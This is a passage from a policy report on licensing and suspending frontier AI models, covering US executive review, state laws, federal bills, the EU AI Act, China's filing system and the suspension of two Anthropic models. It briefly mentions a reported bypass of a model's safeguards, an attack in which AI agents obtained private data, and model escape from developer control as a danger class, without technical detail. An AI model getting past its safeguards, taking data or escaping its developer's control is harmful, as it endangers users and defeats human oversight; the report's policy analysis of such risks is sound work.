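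Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute, and that courts would have blocked any attempt immediately. That may be true of a formal permit, but the Commerce Department soon used a different power, export controls, to suspend two Anthropic models on June 12. LawAI, which studies AI law, called the powers behind that decision potentially questionable and objected that the company had no due process.

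The framework that the order required was ready in early August. Semafor reported that officials briefed a handful of companies at a meeting on August 4 and told them the government would not publish it. Some in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

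### Whether the voluntary review is a license in practice

Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning government control over release that works like a license but isn't called one in any law. Their best evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. It would start with a small group of partners at the government's request, and it had disclosed their participation to officials. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

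RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said cooperating was the best way to get the model to more people, but that it did not believe such a process should become the "long-term default". Because OpenAI was speaking publicly about its own launch, there is little doubt that the government asked for and got a delay.

The evidence about who chooses the early users is weaker. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report in which two unnamed people said the administration was dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had itself chosen the users of Mythos through a program called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar program. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

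Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, is the most detailed case against the arrangement. He argues that the administration's steps together let the president set the standards for new models and decide who gets them early and when the public does, though no single step created a licensing regime. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any law behind it. Without public rules, he writes, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart without anyone outside knowing.

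Critics on the right agree with much of this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, argues that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, which may start with public safety and extend to political speech. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would turn into involuntary approval, and in his Hyperdimensional essay in late June he wrote that events had proved him right. As SmarterX summarizes it, he proposes that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework, so that officials would not have to clear every model.

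The administration can point out that the text of the order doesn't require any developer to take part. Keeping the process informal may also be practical, because a written standard for hacking ability could be out of date within months, whereas officials who talk to developers can respond to each new model. But this is a reason for rules that an agency can revise quickly, and it doesn't justify keeping companies from reading the current ones.

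The American review is an odd case under the four marks. No published rule required OpenAI to get permission to launch GPT-5.6 as planned. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models away from the public, and Conner concludes that it had good reason to treat the request as an order. This is plausible, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. The government can inspect a model if the developer agrees. It has also shown that it can remove a model from the market, using a law that Congress did not write for that purpose.

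Continuing conditions are the hardest to judge, because nobody outside the process knows what the framework contains. Some conditions are appearing elsewhere. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company that misses the deadline may face no legal penalty, but it will still need the administration's goodwill to release its next model.

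The companies therefore carry some of the burdens of a license without its usual protections, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right to appeal. Customers are also worse off, because a hospital can read the terms of a provider's license and plan for the risk that the provider loses it, but can't do the same with a framework it isn't allowed to see.

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, but none of these laws creates a license. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

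California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

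A large developer also violates SB 53 if it does not follow its own published framework. This is a continuing condition, but the company writes it, so a developer could publish a fairly weak framework, follow it and stay within the law. The developer also does not have to wait for anyone to read the framework before it releases a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to register with the state but not to get its approval for their models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the New York and California laws with the House discussion draft of June 2026. Both states use revenue only to decide which developers count as large, while the draft would have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. A startup with little revenue that trained a very large model would therefore have had some duties under the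 state laws and none under the draft.

These laws could still make a later license easier to run. An authority that had collected several years of incident reports would know more about which safeguards fail than one that started without them. The reports would also help hospitals and other customers if the states published the important findings.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned the safety provisions of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it partly specifies how to count them. Developers must add the operations used in any later substantial modification to those used in the original training run, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office.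 A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, and developers that spend more on AI fall into higher tiers.

The bill would require these companies to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent verification organizations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It therefore includes continuing conditions and a form of inspection, but developers would not need permission to release a model.

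The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, complained that the bill still leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to its developer. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the developer would decide whether to release the model and the secretary could step in only if the risk was catastrophic and imminent.

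*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sets a high bar by defining a catastrophic risk as one that would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents obtained a limited amount of private data, would almost certainly not have met this definition, even though the power extends to internal use.

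The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the state rules would lose their force immediately, while the private market for audits would take years to develop, so society would have had less protection during those years than before.

Trahan changed her approach after the election. On November 19 she published an outline under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues note that her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. At the beginning of December, Obernolte had not joined the revised bill.

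### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on the power to shut down AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House, also on July 23. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that covered companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

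The bill applies only if the computing used to train a system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt even a dangerous new system during its first year on sale, because it would have no earnings from the year before. Regulators could avoid this by treating successive versions of a model as one system. But the test makes some sense if the aim is to protect society from the failure of systems that many people already use.

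The bill makes less sense as a response to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. An incident is reportable only if it occurs outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so it is unclear, as Broadband Breakfast points out, whether the bill would cover a similar incident.

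Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. He gained influence when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a sufficiently grave danger. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* No other department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would presumably have had to go to court before it used export controls against Anthropic in June.

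Under the draft, evaluators from a Commerce Department registry would examine developers and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent threat. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even when its fee is fixed. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, which is a reason to examine the high bar for suspension carefully. The court hearing is easier to defend because it would also protect customers and rival companies from a hasty or vindictive order.

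### The bills that followed the election

The bills that appeared after the November election come much closer to a license. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on November 10. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

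If the agency missed its 60-day deadline, the developer could go ahead. The US drug law of 1938 had the same rule, with the drawback described earlier, though it does protect developers and their customers from an endless review. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work, but how well the bill works will depend on the agency's ability to finish on time.

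Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A statute could still improve on current practice if it set a public standard and let applicants appeal.

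The SAFE AI Act, a third proposal, is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they were deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any that were unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, because it would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

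| Proposal | Who would examine the model | What would let the developer release it |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Carrying out the agency's recommendations, or a missed deadline |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Meeting federal standards, unless the secretary blocks the release |
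| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The developer's own decision, unless the government blocks the release |

The Senate had started on a more cautious approach before the election. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws. The main bills of early December, by contrast, would all leave stricter state laws in place.

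### What the companies ask for, and what could pass

On November 30, AI company leaders renewed their calls for limits. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported for Axios that Amodei had suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

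Altman and Brockman's idea is very close to a license in its logic, though they did not use the word, because the developer carries the burden of proof and must wait until it has met it. How close it comes in practice depends much on who would judge the proof. Amodei's position is harder to classify. His company's October draft would allow a suspension only by court order, whereas The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he now wants the government to be able to halt any model that has become too powerful to contain easily. The two positions may be compatible, since that plan could still require a court order.

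David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because startups, unlike large developers, can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance. VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September.

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and much further from the two-thirds needed to override a veto. According to AP, Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, so a licensing law would need either his signature or many Republican votes. A narrower law, such as a temporary power to stop a model in an emergency, seems more likely because Republicans have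 already sponsored versions of it.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's rules have three of the four marks of a license. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

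The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the serious risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it.

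The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model, through the provider's ordinary interface or with deeper access, such as to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

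But the provider can notify the Commission, release the model the next day and deal with any objections later. This avoids the delays of a license. The Commission's power to withdraw applies to a particular model, so the provider's other services can continue. However, a recall comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### China's filing system

China's filing system works like a license for chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. This covers most public chatbots. Companies that use AI only internally or for research are exempt, so the system does not cover training a model.

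The company submits its documents and test results to the provincial internet regulator, which examines the service and passes the case to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company launches once its filing is complete. Because regulators can hold up a filing until they are satisfied, the company in practice needs their permission. They can also inspect the service later and suspend it for violations. The James Madison Institute, in a warning to the US government, says that the Chinese government holds "veto power" over AI products, which is a fair description for services offered to the public.

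A 2024 technical standard indicates what applicants have to show. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When it tests a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. Western regulators could sensibly copy the 5 percent limit, because it stops a developer from passing a safety test with a model that refuses everything.

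The 31 risks are mostly about content and include threats to the political system, discrimination, violations of commercial rules and infringements of personal rights. A model could therefore pass this test and still be very good at hacking power companies. China's experience shows that a government can run advance approval for many AI services, but it provides little evidence on whether approval reduces the dangers that Western advocates of licensing worry about.

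The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or between four and five a week. The total has grown since. Another 105 applications built on already filed models had completed a simpler registration with provincial offices. ControlAI's proposal for almost automatic approval of similar applications would work in much the same way. These figures leave out applicants that the regulators turned away or that gave up, so they do not show how strict the system is.

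### The regimes compared

The entries for bills and drafts describe what they would do if Congress passed them.

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Permission in advance | Continuing conditions | Inspection | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review under Order 14409 | Operating under an unpublished framework | Not in law, but OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request | None published | Yes, if the developer agrees | Not in the order, but the government has used export controls |
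| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | No | Yes | Mainly through the developer's own reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill under revision | No | Yes | Yes, by independent organizations | Yes, in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No | Yes, mainly the ability to shut down | Mainly through incident reports | Yes, after a serious incident |
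| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced as of October | No | Yes | Yes, by registered evaluators | Only by court order |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | Yes, unless the agency misses its deadline | Yes, the agency's recommendations | Yes, before release and after major changes | No general power reported |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Yes | Yes | Yes, by independent organizations | Yes, for dangerous models |
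| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Testing first, with a power to block | Yes | Yes, by government evaluators | Yes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, model by model |
| China's filing system | In force since August 2023 | Yes, for most public chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes |

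## Suspending and revoking a license

Larch, the fictional developer in the earlier example, now has its license and is selling its model. The authority still has to check whether Larch follows the conditions, and it needs penalties that don't do more damage than the breach.

### Supervising a license holder

Incident reports are the easiest source of information for an AI authority, because the company does most of the work. But a company may hide an incident for which it could lose its license. Aviation deals with this partly by rewarding people who report. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and the FAA generally does not fine or suspend someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days. An AI authority could make a similar promise to providers that quickly report and repair an accidental breach, but the promise should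 not cover a breach that the provider concealed.

Inspectors can look for what the reports leave out. They might pick twenty of Larch's past updates at random and ask for the test results for each, or pose as customers to see whether Larch has kept its filters on.

A resident evaluator works inside the company all year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every US nuclear power plant and limits how long each can stay, so they don't become too close to the plant's managers. A resident evaluator at OpenAI who could read its internal alerts would have had about six weeks to ask about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators would need the right to report to the authority without the company's consent.

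Nuclear regulation also offers a way to decide which changes need new approval. A plant operator may change equipment and procedures without approval unless the change would, for example, make an accident more than minimally more likely or make a new kind of accident possible. The operator records its reasoning, and inspectors check a sample. Larch could likewise release most updates without waiting for approval and keep a record. It would have to ask first if an update removed a safeguard the authority had relied on, gave the model new powers such as running programs on customers' computers, or raised the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by more than an agreed margin.

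Larch should install repairs to its safeguards first and let the authority examine them afterward. If an outsider finds a way around its filters, waiting several weeks for a review would leave the weakness open.

### The enforcement pyramid

Most breaches will be small, such as an incident report that arrives three days late. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher penalties only if the company does not put things right. They drew the penalties as a pyramid, because a regulator should use the mild ones at the bottom often and the severe ones at the top rarely. The table applies their pyramid to Larch, from the mildest penalty to the most severe, and adds a limit on growth.

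| Step | What the authority might do | Effect on existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Ask Larch to send its reports on time | None |
| Warning | Set a written deadline for repairing a filter | None |
| Civil penalty | Fine Larch for each day it misses the deadline | Little or none |
| Criminal penalty | Refer an executive who faked test results to prosecutors | Usually none |
| Limit on growth | Forbid new customers and new models | None at first |
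| Suspension | Stop the service until Larch repairs the fault | They lose the service for a time |
| Revocation | End Larch's right to operate | They have to move elsewhere for good |

The regulator moves back down the pyramid to milder steps when the company cooperates. The mild steps depend on the threat of severe ones, since Larch is more likely to answer a polite letter if it knows a fine could follow.

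This approach suits AI in that a few large developers would deal with the same officials for years, so each would have a reason to build a reputation for cooperating. It works less well when the first breach could be a disaster. If Larch has left its model's parameters on an unprotected server, the authority can't begin with a letter. Braithwaite allows a grave danger to override the presumption of starting at the bottom, but officials would then have to judge within hours how grave the danger was. They could also be more lenient with companies they liked, so the authority should publish its criteria for moving up a step.

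Fines have to be large to matter to a frontier developer. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in in less than 12 minutes at its run-rate revenue of $47 billion. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of yearly revenue, equals about 11 days of sales.

Limiting a company's growth can be expensive for the company without cutting off its customers. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The limit lasted until June 2025, and customers kept their accounts throughout. But limiting growth doesn't address a danger in a model that people are already using.

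### Why a provider may not believe the threat

A threat to shut down a provider becomes less believable as others depend on it more. If three hundred hospitals write their discharge letters with Larch's model, its managers can guess that the authority will tolerate almost anything short of a catastrophe. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this problem in agencies whose only real power was to close a business. The public would accept closure only in extreme cases, so companies had little to fear the rest of the time.

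Auditing is a real example. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its criminal conviction in 2002, leaving the world's biggest companies with four large auditors. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million. Many observers concluded that KPMG had become too important to prosecute.

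The more society depends on a model, the harder it is for an authority to justify suspending the provider's license, because each day without the service does more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause a disaster if it stays in service, *H* the harm the disaster would do, *c* the harm to society from each day without the service, and *d* the number of days the suspension lasts. Suspension is justified when *p* × *H* is greater than *c* × *d*, so *p* must be above (*c* × *d*) ÷ *H*.

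Suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion, and an 18-day suspension would cost hospitals and other customers $200 million a day (all the figures are invented). The suspension would cost $3.6 billion in total, so the authority could justify it only if it believed the probability of disaster was above 36 percent. A 50-day suspension would cost as much as the disaster, so no probability would be high enough to justify it. If a continuity plan cut the daily cost to $20 million, an 18-day suspension would cost $360 million and be justified at any probability above 3.6 percent.

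The formula also implies that a provider is safer from suspension when its customers can't easily leave, which gives it a reason to keep them locked in. An authority can remove some of this protection by making a continuity plan a license condition.

The model assumes that suspension removes the whole danger. If attackers could do half as much harm with another company's AI, the thresholds would double to 72 percent and 7.2 percent. The model also treats every day of a suspension alike, although the first may be the worst because nobody is ready, or the tenth because the backlog has grown. Finally, it compares suspension only with doing nothing, although a better filter might remove most of the danger in two days.

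The calculation leaves out some harms and benefits. If the authority backs down, other providers learn that they can ignore it, and if it suspends a license recklessly, customers learn not to rely on any licensed service. The people a suspension disrupts may also not be the ones it protects. The most serious problem is that nobody can calculate *p* with any confidence, so officials who want to suspend a model can always choose an estimate above the threshold.

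### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced one frontier developer to withdraw models that were in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found and reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

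At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without an export license. The ban applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company says it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The head of the security company Indusface told Business Standard that this happened within ninety minutes (*Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*). Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (National Law Review, 2026).

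On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported that the partners were more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because its users were few and known. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the letter, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 on July 1, first on its own services.

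The government never fully explained its reasons in public. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy of the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without offering evidence of it.

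An unnamed official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. A better filter would address the bypass, identity checks would address foreign spies, and the government needs time to strengthen its systems. The order was also poorly suited to the bypass, because banning foreign nationals would not stop an American criminal from using it.

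The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both the company's account and that of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. The table adds what unnamed people told reporters.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic's side | The government's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the bypass was | It exposed minor, known flaws that other public models could also find | It could help make a cyber weapon work, according to Sacks |
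| Whether the government had accepted the launch | Officials tested Fable 5 and approved it, a person close to the company told Reuters | Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, one of them told Axios |
| Whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it | Officials gave it only spoken evidence of a narrow problem | They asked it to repair or withdraw the model, and it refused, according to Sacks |

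Anthropic's strongest evidence is a comparison with other models. In one case in the Amazon report, Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says all eight other models it tried, including some much weaker ones, could do the same. Amazon or the government could check this by repeating the test, but the published result is Anthropic's own. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic two days after the order, though they may not have seen the government's evidence.

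The government's account is harder to trust because of its political conflict with Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was already fighting the blacklisting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, although officials may not have had a similar report about them.

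Anthropic's repair was a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also stops more harmless programming requests. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about bypasses. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is how a licensing authority would describe its work (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

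### What the suspension cost, and whether it paid

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much the shutdown harmed Anthropic's customers. Forrester's *Total Recall* called a substantial effect on business customers unlikely, because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. That was an analyst's judgment, made while the models were still off. The most dramatic claim comes from Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company that sued the government on June 23. It called the harm "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some of its developers, Canadians working in Canada, lost access. But a plaintiff has good reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and no court tested the claim.

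The available figures concern Anthropic itself. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's decision, and then recovered. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses data on business spending, found that 43.5 percent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. So the company does not seem to have lost many business customers for long. But that share covers all its products, so it cannot isolate the effect of the suspension.

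The disruption was probably mild because Fable 5 was three days old and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. The case is therefore a poor guide to the effects of suspending a model that hospitals have used for two years, or a company's license to operate at all. Even switching to another model from the same provider takes work. National Law Review advised customers to check their data restrictions, promises to clients and testing procedures before switching.

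Under the formula above, a low daily cost means that even a small probability of disaster could justify the suspension. The order may well have been justified if Sacks is right about the bypass. But if Anthropic is right that attackers could get the same help from other public models, the suspension removed almost none of the danger and was not worth even a low cost. The decision therefore depended on a comparison with other models, which officials could have made before sending the letter.

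The order's legality is also uncertain. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had concluded in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein nonetheless found the legal framework plausible on its face, especially for a model's parameters.

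The government could argue that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States still exclude that version. No court settled the question. Legion's case ended after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

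### What a suspension law should specify

A licensing law should first state what officials have to prove. Anthropic complained that developers and governments had no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to act on, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion matters most for suspension because it measures how much danger suspending the model would remove. An authority could use these criteria but set its own thresholds, since regulated companies should not write the standard alone. It could also require stronger evidence for a long suspension than for one that lasts a few days.

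A requirement for written notice would have settled part of the dispute over Fable 5, because the presence or absence of a letter would show whether Anthropic had been asked to repair the model. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, already requires a written warning and a chance to comply before an agency suspends or revokes a license. The exceptions are willful violations and cases in which public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Congress exempted export controls from most of this Act, including its ordinary rules on court review, and a licensing law should not repeat that exemption. Notice of an unrepaired weakness should go to the provider privately, because a public announcement would help attackers find it.

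The law should also require officials to find out what an order will do in practice. The order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models also cut off Americans, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. It also shut out people who could have helped. Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use the models while the company was trying to repair them, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access partway through its tests. The British government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). A better order would have exempted repair staff and approved testers from the start. If the only danger were hacking, the authority could order the provider to turn off that ability and leave the rest of the service running.

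CEPA, which studies transatlantic policy, criticized the lack of a warning or transition period. A transition makes sense when a provider has broken a license condition but nobody is in immediate danger. Larch might get 30 days (an invented figure), during which it could take no new customers and would have to help existing ones move. In an emergency, the authority could let hospitals keep an older version of the model while it stopped the dangerous one. It should not give extra time to anonymous users of a model that attackers are already exploiting.

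Aviation has a fast appeals procedure. If the FAA suspends a certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real, and the board must answer within five days. It must then decide the full appeal within 60 days of learning of the emergency. An AI law could copy this procedure and let customers take part as well as the provider. Legion filed its suit eleven days after the order, and the controls ended a week later, so an ordinary lawsuit was too slow to help anyone. The order should also expire after a fixed period unless the authority proves that the danger remains, so that a weak case can't keep a model off the market for months.

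### Acting first or asking a judge first

Speed is the main argument for letting officials act alone. An attacker who has learned how to get past a model's safeguards can use the method within minutes and share it with others. Officials may also have secret intelligence that they can't quickly put before a court, and few judges know how to assess a test of a model's hacking ability.

Prior court approval protects a provider against mistakes and revenge. It also protects customers, since a later court victory cannot undo the days they spent without service. Rozenshtein describes the Fable 5 letter as "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. A judge would at least have asked what the bypass made possible and whether other models could do the same. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control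 the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the government had.

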